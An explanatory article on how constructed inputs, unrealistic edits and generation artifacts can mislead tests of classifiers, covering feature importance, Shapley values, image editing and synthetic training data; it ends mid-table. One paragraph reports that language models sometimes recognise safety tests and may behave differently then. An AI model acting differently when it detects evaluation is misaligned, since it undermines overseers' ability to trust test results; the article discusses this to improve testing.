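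The error occurred with neural networks and with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but not with linear models, which extend the same straight-line relationship everywhere. So it requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to behave differently away from the data.

Hooker and Mentch explain the error with a simpler case, in which the outcome depends only on feature 1. Feature 2 is closely correlated with feature 1, so the training examples lie near a line. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training examples in the same region as the new input. If feature 1 is high and feature 2 is low, there are hardly any examples nearby, so the tree has to use examples from one end of the line or the other. Some trees use examples that match the input on feature 1, and others use examples that match it on feature 2. The forest's prediction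 therefore depends on feature 2, even though the outcome doesn't. Neural networks had a different problem. When the researchers trained 100 of them, the predictions varied much more between networks away from the line than near it.

The forest resembles program C. Its output depends mostly on feature 1 near the data, and also on feature 2 elsewhere. Shuffling accurately measures the forest's average behaviour on the shuffled inputs, but that average is a misleading guide to its behaviour on the data.

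One remedy is to replace a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the other features. Another is to remove or shuffle the feature and train a new model. Both can give quite different results from ordinary shuffling. In bicycle rental data, temperature seemed important when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it, but unimportant when they also trained a new model on the shuffled data. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), states that every remedy requires at least one more model.

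Neither remedy helps with perfect confounding. For a linear model that gives a feature the weight β, Hooker and Mentch show that the expected importance under the first remedy is

2β² × the variance of the feature that remains once the other features are known

If another feature predicts this one perfectly, no variance remains, so the importance is zero however large β is. In HappyFaces, the only plausible word for a smiling face is "HAPPY", so the tester would replace "HAPPY" with "HAPPY" and conclude that the word doesn't matter. Training a new model without the word doesn't help either, because the new model can use the facial expression instead and be just as accurate. Both remedies measure what a feature adds to the others, and a perfectly confounded feature adds nothing.

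In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose three alternatives. One transforms each feature so that its values follow a bell curve, shuffles only the part that the other features can't predict, and reverses the transformation. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other. The points are then realistic, so they can't separate perfectly confounded features.

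Borgonovo and colleagues also mention a result that favours unrestricted shuffling. The average squared change in a model's output after this shuffling is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. Unrestricted shuffling can therefore detect a dependence that the realistic methods miss, but it can't show whether the model depends on the feature near the data or only far from it.

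### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. A program calculates them by revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output, and averaging over every possible order. The result depends on how the program fills in the features it hasn't revealed yet. The interventional version ignores the revealed features when choosing these values, which can produce impossible inputs. The observational version uses only values consistent with the revealed features.

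Suppose the greenhouse averages 20°, both thermometers read 30°, and program A reports 30°. The Shapley values must add up to the extra 10°. The interventional version gives all 10° to the first thermometer, the only one that A uses. In the observational version, each reading determines the other, so whichever thermometer is considered first gets all 10°. Averaging over the two orders gives each thermometer 5°.

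In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model didn't use body mass index, but the observational version gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with the features the model did use.

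This would be a defect in an explanation of a loan decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one, because the observational ranking included features that the model barely used, and changing those made little difference.

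Biologists looking for the genes behind a drug response care less about a particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that the model had not used.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because using the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on inputs that never occur.

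A tester who wants to know which feature a classifier uses should be true to the model, because an observational method would give the expression half the credit for the answers of a classifier that uses only the word. But this can also mislead, as with program C. If the greenhouse's temperature varies widely, the interventional version pairs readings that are usually more than a degree apart, so it gives almost all the credit for C's output to the second thermometer. That is accurate for C's behaviour over all possible inputs, but wrong for the inputs it actually receives.

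### Removing words from a text

Explanations of text classifiers often depend on removing words. If the classifier's confidence falls when a word is removed, that word seems to have mattered. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines why removing words is a problem when the shortened text is unlike the training data.

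They reject the usual argument that we can't tell whether the missing word or the unfamiliar input changed the output. For a single trained model, they say, the cause is clear because the tester replaced the word and the output changed as a result. They argue instead that people expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data. But if the data never included anything like the altered input, the model's response depends heavily on accidental factors, such as the random numbers that training started from.

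Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester "removes" each word by replacing it with a special placeholder. Every explanation then compares the model's output for a word with its output for the placeholder. The model never saw the placeholder during this training, so nothing in the data determined the second output.

To compare ways of removing words, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two similar language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more familiar to the model.

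The model was most accurate when words were replaced with the placeholder or when its attention mechanism was made to ignore them. Replacing words with zeros gave accuracy up to 10 percentage points lower. Averaging the model's answers over realistic replacements suggested by another language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising if accuracy measures familiarity, because texts with realistic replacements should look the most natural. A likely reason is that fluent replacements can change the meaning. If "dull" becomes "charming", a good classifier should change its answer. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

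Hase and colleagues solve this problem by also training the model on shortened texts. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label and between 5% and 50% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

The extra training also changed how good the explanations seemed. In one test on the sentence pairs, a program tried many random sets of words and kept the set that best preserved the model's confidence in its original answer. When only those words remained, confidence rose by 1.5 points with ordinary models but fell by 15.4 points with the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues argue that when the shortened texts are unlike a model's training data, it is easier to find a few words that make the model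 very confident. If so, some words seemed to explain the ordinary models' answers only by accident. But retraining produces a different model, so a tester can't simply examine it to find out what the original learned.

### Blacking out parts of an image

Removing part of an image is harder than removing a word, because convolutional networks need a complete rectangle of pixels. Testers usually cover the unwanted part with black, grey or a blur. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the covering itself often affects a network's prediction. When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were covered.

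They compared this network with a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can process any subset of them, so they could remove a patch by leaving it out. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs, either at random or starting with the most or least relevant.

The ResNet-50's predictions soon changed even when the least relevant squares were removed first. With a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original object, and categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton were unusually common. The transformer's predictions stayed the same for much longer, and when they did change, the new ones were usually related to the old, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The main comparison changed both the network and the method of removal, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

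A network's response to an unfamiliar input need not be random. If a photograph of a flatworm is covered in black squares, "crossword" is a reasonable answer, because the squares are familiar from photographs of crosswords, though not of flatworms. The mistake reveals something about how the network recognises crosswords, but not what the tester wanted to know about flatworms.

Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, a popular method that covers different parts of an image to find which ones matter most, using eight different colours as the cover. For the ResNet-50, the explanations from different colours agreed little more than random ones would. Covering the regions that LIME rated most important changed the network's answers no faster than covering random regions. Training the ResNet-50 on images with half their squares missing greatly reduced the problem.

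A tester could instead fill the gap with something realistic. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, point out that realistic fillings can be so similar to the original that important regions seem not to matter, whereas unrealistic ones make unimportant regions seem important. They looked for fillings that differ as much as possible from the original but still fit the data, and tested them on handwritten digits. With perfect confounding, no such filling exists for a single feature, because only the original value fits the data.

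### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

All the edits so far require the tester to choose what to change. A program can instead search for a change that flips the classifier's answer, which might reveal a feature nobody had thought of. The simplest method is gradient ascent. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score f for the target category, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats:

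new x = x + step size × gradient of f(x)

Gradient ascent on a classifier's score usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks almost the same to a person but that the classifier labels differently. Dombrowski and colleagues show a face that a classifier first labels as not blond. After gradient ascent, the classifier is about 99% confident that the person is blond, but the only change is a little noise. The researchers explain that an image can change in a huge number of directions, and very few of them lead along the data manifold, so the direction that changes the score fastest is very likely to lead off it.

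Their solution is to search among a generator's inputs instead of among pixels. The generator g turns a list of numbers z into an image, and the program changes z:

new z = z + step size × gradient of f(g(z))

Every image in this search comes from the generator, so a well-trained generator keeps the search close to the manifold. The hair now becomes visibly blond. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that these edits usually changed the predictions of other, simpler classifiers, whereas the adversarial noise didn't. This suggests the noise relied on peculiarities of one network.

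This method has the same limitation as the generator. If the generator learned only from the labelled HappyFaces images, the search will probably turn a smiling face marked "HAPPY" into an unsmiling face marked "SAD". That change flips the output of both an emotion classifier and a text classifier, so the image doesn't show which feature mattered, even if it is perfectly realistic.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on realism. In the authors' view, an unrealistic edit that clearly and correctly reveals the feature a classifier uses is more valuable than a realistic edit that doesn't. They add that keeping edits on the data manifold isn't enough, because a classifier can have accidental weaknesses there too. Their method searches with a smoother imitation of the classifier,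 which has fewer of these weaknesses, and forces successive edits to differ from each other.

One of their tests used pictures of a square on a plain background. The brightness of the square was supposed to determine the label, but the brightness of the background was correlated with it, and the classifier learned to use the background. Their method's edits flipped the classifier's answer for every picture, while edits from three earlier methods flipped it for between 3% and 32% of pictures. A simulated user who knew the right answers then used the edits to correct the training data. The retrained classifier made 93% fewer errors on data without the correlation. With the earlier methods, the results ranged from 9% fewer errors to 3% more.

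However, their own results show that realism still helps. When they removed the step that keeps images near the manifold, the method flipped only 49% of the answers, and the reduction in errors fell from 93% to 33%. More of the flips also seemed to exploit peculiarities of one network, since only 41% worked on a second network that imitated the classifier, down from 96%. So realism seems valuable mainly because it prevents adversarial noise, and a tester shouldn't reject a revealing edit only because it looks artificial.

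On celebrity photographs, the method found two changes that stopped a classifier from predicting "blond". One darkened the hair, and the other made the person look more masculine, for instance by adding a beard. The second shows that hair colour was confounded with gender, which a tester who edited only hair would have missed.

### Natural and artificial stimuli

Psychologists had a similar dispute long before neural networks were common. Most experiments use systematic design, in which the experimenter varies one or a few features and holds the rest constant. Egon Brunswik advocated an alternative, representative design, most fully in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). In representative design, the experimenter either samples situations at random from the environment or creates situations that preserve its properties (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage,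 2004, *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*). The rule behind this approach, according to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022), is that we may generalise results only to the kinds of circumstances we have sampled.

Brunswik's rule is a good guide to interpreting test scores. The 1,200 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture aren't a random sample of any population, so a network's score on them doesn't estimate how often it relies on texture in ordinary photographs. But representative design can't separate perfectly confounded features. Brunswik wanted researchers to separate the features' effects when they analyse the data, which is possible only if the data include some cases where the features don't occur together.

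His approach also requires deciding which environment to sample. A representative sample of the HappyFaces training data contains no smiling faces marked "SAD", but the photographs a customer later gives the classifier might contain many. If so, off-diagonal images represent the classifier's use better than its training data does.

Neuroscientists disputed the same question in the December 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Much of what they knew about vision came from showing animals simple patterns, such as bars and gratings. Felsen and Dan (2005) wrote in *A natural approach to studying vision* that the goal is to understand how the brain processes what animals see in nature. This requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli, and a growing number of researchers doubted that simple patterns were enough.

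*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) replied that natural images make it hard to tell why a neuron responds. Their features are correlated, so a neuron that seems to respond to one feature may be responding to another that usually accompanies it. Researchers can correct for this only by making assumptions about how the neuron works. The paper also pointed out that all the recent improvements to the standard model of the primary visual cortex had come from work with artificial stimuli. It recommended using artificial stimuli to build models and natural ones to test them, but accepted that natural stimuli may be the best way to begin studying neurons whose workings are unknown.

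Tests on natural inputs can miss errors too. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* reports that models of human vision fitted to databases of natural images misrepresented some basic visual effects, and that simple artificial patterns exposed the problem.

Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, thinks supporters of the two kinds of stimuli have more in common than they realise. Simple patterns and random noise work well for neurons near the eye, but neurons deeper in the visual system respond to so few images that noise will almost never include one. Computer-generated images are a middle ground. Some drive these deeper neurons harder than any natural image does, much as the striped rod did with gull chicks, and they also expose errors in models of those neurons. Victor adds that visual systems evolved for natural scenes but still cope well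 with things they have never encountered.

Rust and Movshon's recommendation suits classifiers well. A tester can use constructed inputs to form a hypothesis, such as that the classifier relies on the word, and then test it by predicting the classifier's answers to new natural photographs. Photographs with misspelled, faint or partly hidden words would be a useful test even if every word agreed with the face. If the classifier becomes less confident as the words become harder to read, that supports the hypothesis using inputs much closer to the training data than the constructed ones.

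### Checking whether an input is too unfamiliar

A tester can first check whether the classifier recognises the parts of a constructed input. In the cue-conflict experiments, a large share of answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, which suggested that the classifier often didn't recognise them. It isn't enough for people to recognise the parts, because people can easily ignore black squares that confuse a network. To check whether covering a word changes the answer because the word is missing, the tester can cover an equally large patch of plain background. If this changes the answer as often, the cause is probably the covering itself rather than the loss of the word.

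A tester who has the training data can also train several copies of the classifier from different random starting points. Suppose the copies agree on ordinary images but disagree on smiling faces marked "SAD". If each copy consistently follows either the word or the expression, the copies have probably learned different features. If each copy's answers vary from face to face for no apparent reason, the images are probably too unfamiliar for the answers to show which feature it learned.

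Graded edits show where a classifier's behaviour changes. Suppose a tester keeps the second thermometer at 20° and slowly raises the first. Program C's output rises with it to 21°, then suddenly falls back to 20°. The rise shows that C follows the first thermometer near the training data, and the fall shows that its rule changes further away. A single test at 30° and 10° would have missed this. With images, the tester could fade the word or weaken the smile in steps and record the classifier's confidence each time. A sudden change in the final label isn't suspicious by itself, because every classifier switches labels somewhere.

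Searching a generator's inputs automatically produces graded edits. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) show the intermediate images in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*. In one example, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. As the search lengthened the stroke at the top left, the network's probability for 6 rose at each step, which makes it easier to see what the network had missed.

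The most direct way to avoid unnatural images is to photograph real objects in unusual combinations. ObjectNet, a large test set from 2019, contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the object's position, the background and the camera angle. Some show chairs lying on their backs, for example. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet did much worse on these photographs. Editing artifacts can't explain the drop, because nobody edited the images. But several features changed at once, so the drop alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

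To isolate one feature, a tester can stage pairs of photographs. For HappyFaces, the same person could keep smiling while holding a card that reads "HAPPY" in one photograph and "SAD" in the other. This works only for things that people can rearrange, such as cards, objects and backgrounds, so it can't produce a photograph of a living cat with an elephant's skin.

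## Traces left by editing and generation

Staged photographs need no editing, but most constructed inputs are made with an editor or a generator, which usually leaves artifacts. An artifact is a trace of an input's construction that a classifier can detect, even if people can't see it. Examples include a faint grid of pixels and the edge of a pasted patch.

An image can be unfamiliar to a classifier without containing artifacts. A photograph of a chair lying on its back may be unfamiliar, but it has no editing artifacts. Artifacts can also be familiar. JPEG compression leaves traces in most pictures on the web, so any classifier trained on such pictures is familiar with those traces. An artifact biases a comparison when it occurs more often in one set of images than in the other. If a tester compares edited images with untouched ones, the classifier may respond to the traces of editing rather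 than to the feature the tester changed.

### Editing an image without changing it

The best control, called symmetric processing, is to put the original image through the same editor without making the change. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) show how much difference this can make in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. They studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a photograph. The usual inpainting programs pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller code and rebuilds the image from it. This slightly alters even the pixels outside the mask.

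The researchers showed several versions of each photograph to a detector, which is a classifier trained to distinguish generated images from real ones.

| Version | New content | Background altered by autoencoder | Flagged as generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Passed through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted, then original background restored | Yes | No | 11% |

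The rate for the inpainted images was 88 percentage points higher than for the untouched images, but 2 points lower than for images that only went through the autoencoder. The detector was therefore responding almost entirely to changes made by the autoencoder.

Symmetric processing can also hide a real effect. When the detector already flags 91% of the images, new content can't raise the rate much. With the original background restored, the new content and the border around it raised the rate from 1% to 11%. The border probably didn't cause the increase, because an inpainting method that works directly on pixels and needs no pasting gave 10%. So the detector responded a little to the new content, but the effect was visible only in the versions without the autoencoder's traces.

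Ordinary classifiers are less sensitive to such traces, but the traces can still change a conclusion. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to make the backgrounds of animal photographs simpler or more complex. As a control, they added noise to the photographs and removed it without directing the model to make any change. The table shows the accuracy two classifiers lost, in percentage points.

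| | No change requested | Simpler background | More complex background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| CLIP, without training on ImageNet | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 |

Li and colleagues call the loss from processing negligible compared with the losses from the edits. That is roughly right for ResNet-50 but not for CLIP, where processing alone could account for about two-fifths of the loss with simpler backgrounds. Subtracting the loss from processing also changes which classifier looks more robust to complex backgrounds. CLIP lost more accuracy than ResNet-50 before the subtraction but less after it (10.4 points against 11.4). This assumes that the losses from processing and editing simply add up, which may not be true.

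The control must also use the same settings as the edit. In this study, background edits used 50 denoising steps and object-size edits used 25. Enlarging the animal lowered CLIP's score by only 3.3 points, less than the drop from 50 steps of processing with no edit, so a control made for one kind of edit may not suit another.

When an editor follows written instructions, the tester can ask for no change as a control. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes this control for 500 images. The editor removed an object in one version of each image and had to preserve everything in the other. Removing an object shifted a vision-language model's answer probabilities by about 0.06 more than the no-change edit did, on a scale from 0 to 1, so traces common to both versions can't explain the whole effect. But the editor had to fill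 a hole only when it removed an object, so removing an irrelevant object of the same size would be a stricter control.

*PRISM* (2025), which describes a method for editing medical images, reports that reconstructing an image without an edit barely changed a classifier's outputs, so the reconstruction itself was of little concern. A similar control for Vo and colleagues' five-legged animals would put the four-legged pictures through the same extra round of editing, to test whether a classifier can detect the leg or only the editing.

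### Where the traces come from

Many generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it repeatedly until it is the size of an image. This can leave a regular pattern, such as a faint checkerboard.

Autoencoders leave a different trace because they lose fine random detail. A photograph x contains a scene and also random noise from the camera's sensor. The compressed code z has room for the scene but not for most of the noise. If the autoencoder learns to minimise the squared error, its best reconstruction is the average of all the photographs that share the code, written E[x | z]. The variation among photographs then splits into two parts:

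Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The reconstruction keeps only the first part and loses the second, which includes most of the sensor noise, so the rebuilt image is slightly too smooth. Nebioglu and colleagues found that the autoencoder alone produced 97% of the change that inpainting made to the background's fine detail.

File formats can leave traces too. If the real images in a dataset are JPEG files and the generated ones aren't, a classifier can separate them by their compression. To prevent this, researchers now often save all the images in the same way, as Nebioglu and colleagues did.

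Cutting and pasting leaves borders. Li and colleagues criticise an earlier test of background changes for the obvious artifacts this produced. Newer editors that follow written instructions often regenerate the whole image even for a small local change (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*). That leaves no border, but traces can then occur anywhere in the image.

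An editor can also leave a hidden signal that contains information about the original. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in CycleGAN, which learns to convert between two kinds of image. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded the pair for recovering the original photograph x, so that G(F(x)) ≈ x.

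The recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the maps and found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that looked empty. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range ruined the recovery, as did JPEG compression.

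If a similar program learned to turn smiling faces into unsmiling ones and back, an edited face could look completely serious but still contain a faint trace of the smile. If a classifier still labeled that face "happy", the tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use expressions. Slightly blurring or compressing both images in each pair would probably remove this trace, though it could also remove detail that the classifier legitimately uses. The maps also show that recovering the original after two edits isn't good evidence that the first edit visibly preserved everything else.

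### Whether detectors can still find the traces

Research on detectors provides some evidence of how easy these traces are to learn, which partly determines whether a classifier could exploit them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a detector on real photographs and images from one generator, ProGAN, then tested it on ten other generators. They measured average precision, which is 100% if the detector ranks every generated image above every real one and about 50% if it guesses.

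When Wang and colleagues randomly blurred and compressed some of the training images, the detector scored over 88% on eight of the ten generators. On the other two, it scored 64% for a program that sharpens images and 66% for one that swaps faces, down from 94% and 98% without the blurring and compression. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generators of the time shared systematic flaws. This may be because they all built images by repeated enlargement.

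In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that detector on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. As released, it recognised only 9.4% of their images. After they retrained it on 12,660 images, half of them from these generators, its accuracy rose to 84.8%. The best detector they tested reached 88.5%. So the new generators still leave traces, but these differ from the traces left by older generators.

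These traces can be specific to a generator, and researchers then call them fingerprints. In an extreme example from *SciFigDetect* (2026), a test with generated scientific figures, a detector was 97.6% accurate on figures from the generator it was trained on but only 28.4% accurate on figures from another. Ding and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on other recent image collections, to about 70% and 68% for their best detector.

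Starting from a stronger network can give better results. Giakoumoglou and colleagues built a detector by adapting DINOv3, a large network pretrained on images alone. On 14 generators absent from its training, the detector scored a generated image higher than a real one about 97% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with accuracy, because a detector can rank images well but still use the wrong threshold to separate real from generated.

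A tester only needs to know whether traces of editing or generation distinguish the two sides of one particular test, which doesn't require a detector that works on every generator. Nebioglu and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on only the fine detail of the backgrounds, which inpainting should have left unchanged. It ranked an inpainted image above a real one 94% of the time, but did no better than chance after they restored the original backgrounds. A tester can run the same check on any set of edited images by hiding the edited area and seeing whether a classifier can still distinguish edited images from real ones.

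### When "synthetic" predicts the label

A classifier that has never trained on generated images has not been trained to associate their traces with a label, but the traces may still affect its predictions, as they did with CLIP. Training on a mixture of real and generated images is riskier, because the classifier can learn to use the traces as a new shortcut.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, illustrate the problem with waterbirds photographed mostly over water. An engineer adds synthetic landbirds over water to balance the numbers. With invented figures, the images with water might be:

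| Images with water | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 95 | 5 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 95 | 95 |

Overall, water no longer predicts the type of bird. But 95% of the real images with water show waterbirds, and all the synthetic ones show landbirds. A network that can distinguish real images from synthetic ones could label 185 of these 190 images correctly without using any features of the birds. If the engineer added no other synthetic images, the network could predict a landbird whenever an image was synthetic. If the engineer also added synthetic waterbirds over land, the network would need to combine the image's source with its background, but the shortcut would be just as accurate.

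The researchers prove that adding synthetic images can never make the label independent of the background and the source together. Adding images doesn't change the real ones, so the background still predicts the label among those, even if the synthetic set is perfectly balanced.

They address this by training the network on the two sources separately, first on a synthetic set with equal numbers of every combination and then on the real photographs. Neither stage contains both sources, so telling them apart never gives the network an advantage.

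The test used photographs of birds and dogs in which 95% to 99.9% of each category had its usual background. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the synthetic images. The table shows accuracy on real photographs for the combination of animal and background with the worst results.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% |
| Balanced synthetic only | 51.2% |
| Real mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% |
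| Real mixed with synthetic images of rare combinations | 59.5% |
| Real first, then balanced synthetic | 59.6% |
| Balanced synthetic first, then real | 72.6% |

The results on synthetic test images support their explanation. A network that has learned "synthetic and water means landbird" should do badly on synthetic waterbirds over water. Adding only rare combinations gave the lowest worst-group accuracy on synthetic images, 68.7%, compared with 80.7% for mixing in a balanced set and 89.2% for the two-stage method.

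But avoiding the shortcut can't be the only reason the two-stage method works. Training on the real photographs first also keeps the real and synthetic images separate, yet it did no better than adding the rare combinations. Qraitem and colleagues think a network trained in this order adapts too closely to the synthetic images. The second stage of their own method uses the confounded photographs, so the network may relearn the original shortcut from them.

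### Adding traces to real photographs

Artifacts can also hurt a network's performance when they don't predict the label. This can happen if every training image has them and the images the network is later used on don't. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tried to measure this effect separately from that of errors in the images' content.

Researchers trained CLIP further on 139,000 images of aircraft. A simple classifier built on CLIP's output then identified 68.7% of aircraft models correctly when those images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 82.7% when they were real photographs from the generator's own training data. The gap could have come from artifacts in the generated images or from errors such as the wrong number of engines.

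To separate the effect of generator artifacts from that of incorrect content, Geng and colleagues added noise to the real photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting images showed the same aircraft but with the generator's traces, which were stronger when more noise was added. On a noise strength scale from 0 to 1, any amount lowered accuracy for aircraft, while accuracy for ImageNet's broader categories did not drop significantly until the strength reached 0.5. Even at that strength, training on the altered aircraft photographs worked significantly better than training on fully synthetic images. They conclude that artifacts explain part of the gap between real and synthetic training images, and that incorrect content explains much of the rest.

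The experiment probably overstates the effect of artifacts on the aircraft results. Removing noise can blur details that distinguish one aircraft model from another, such as an engine or a wheel, before a person would readily notice the damage. This loss of useful detail would also explain why the effect was smaller on ImageNet, where most categories are easier to tell apart.

### Generated examples that are too typical

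A generated image can also differ from a real one by being too clear an example of its category. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) found this with pictures of injuries. The 362 real images showed actors and medical manikins in simulated disasters, often in poor light or from awkward angles. Many of the generated images were unrealistically clean, with little dirt and the wound in plain view.

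The researchers chose about 50 images from each of several generation methods and gave them to classifiers trained on real images. Recall, the share of each category's images that the classifier finds, was 11% to 45% higher than on matched real images, depending on the method. Part of this difference may come from the selection, because people picked generated images that looked coherent and matched their labels. But testers usually select images the same way, so their tests are likely to have the same bias.

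This bias can hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on generated images in which the features agree and 80% accurate on generated images in which they conflict. The conflict lowers accuracy by 15 points. But if the classifier is also 80% accurate on real photographs in which the features agree, a tester who compares those photographs with the conflicting generated images will see no drop, because the generated images are easier to classify. A tester should therefore generate both kinds of image and compare generated images only with each other. For HappyFaces, this means using the same generator for all four combinations of expression and word.

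### Models that recognise a test

A capable language model may recognise a constructed test from its content, which may be unusually tidy or resemble a published benchmark. Developers have reported in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, that their models sometimes recognise safety tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its answers are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Making both versions of a question look equally test-like keeps the comparison fair, as symmetric processing does for images, but the result still describes only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Building the pairs from real users' requests, with as few changes as possible, leaves fewer signs of a test.

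## Training on constructed inputs

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited, labelled examples to the training data so that an unwanted feature no longer predicts the label. For example, smiling faces marked "SAD" can test whether a classifier follows the expression or the word. Adding those faces to the training data with the label "happy" can change which feature it follows, because a classifier that relies on the word will get them wrong.

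The engineer can make such a face in two ways. She can take a smiling face marked "HAPPY", change the word to "SAD" and keep the label, or take an unsmiling face marked "SAD", add a smile and change the label to "happy". Both edits fill the same off-diagonal cell, but the first works only if the engineer knows that the word is the problem. The second requires knowing only which feature the classifier should use, because it changes the smile and the label but leaves everything else in the picture the same, including the word and any unwanted features that nobody has noticed.

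Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton popularized the second way in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). Crowdworkers edited film reviews and pairs of sentences as little as possible to make the original label wrong. If a worker turns a positive review of a horror film into a negative one, the word "horror" appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either.

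### A linear model of what the edits teach

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use a simple model to work out what a classifier learns from such edits. They call a feature robust if its relationship with the label is the same wherever people use the classifier, and spurious if that relationship can change.

As a numerical example of their model, suppose each film review has three scores, based on what it says about the acting, what it says about the plot, and how much it makes the film sound like a romance. The label y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The acting score averages 0.6y, the plot score 0.8y and the romance score 1.0y, each with a standard deviation of 1 around that average. Romance is the spurious feature, because the reviewers in this dataset happened to like romances.

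A linear classifier multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. Fitting it by least squares gives the weights w that solve

Cov(x, x) w = Cov(x, y)

where x is the list of scores. Write μ for the list of averages (0.6, 0.8, 1.0). Then Cov(x, y) is μ, and Cov(x, x) is I + μμᵀ. The identity matrix I is each score's own variation, and μμᵀ is the variation that the scores share because they all depend on the label. The solution is

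w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²)

where ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared averages. Here that sum is 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2, so each weight is a third of the average. Romance gets the largest weight because it predicts the label best, and nothing in the data marks it as spurious.

Now suppose workers edit every review and reverse its label. The ideal edit shifts each robust score by −2 times its average, so a positive review's acting score goes from about 0.6 to about −0.6. The romance score stays the same, so it matches the wrong label in the edited copies as often as it matches the right one in the originals. Over both sets, it is unrelated to the label and to the other two scores, so its weight is zero. The other scores get weights of μ/(1 + 0.36 + 0.64), or half their averages, which is what the classifier would have learned without the romance score.

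If the workers edit only the comments about acting, the comments about the plot stay favourable while the label becomes negative. The plot score then behaves like the romance score, and its weight also falls to zero. Joshi and He call these incomplete edits.

The table gives the weights in each case and the resulting accuracy on new reviews. The accuracy depends on whether romance has the same relation to the label as in training, no relation, or the opposite relation.

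| Edits in the training data | Weights: acting, plot, romance | Romance as in training | Romance unrelated | Romance reversed |
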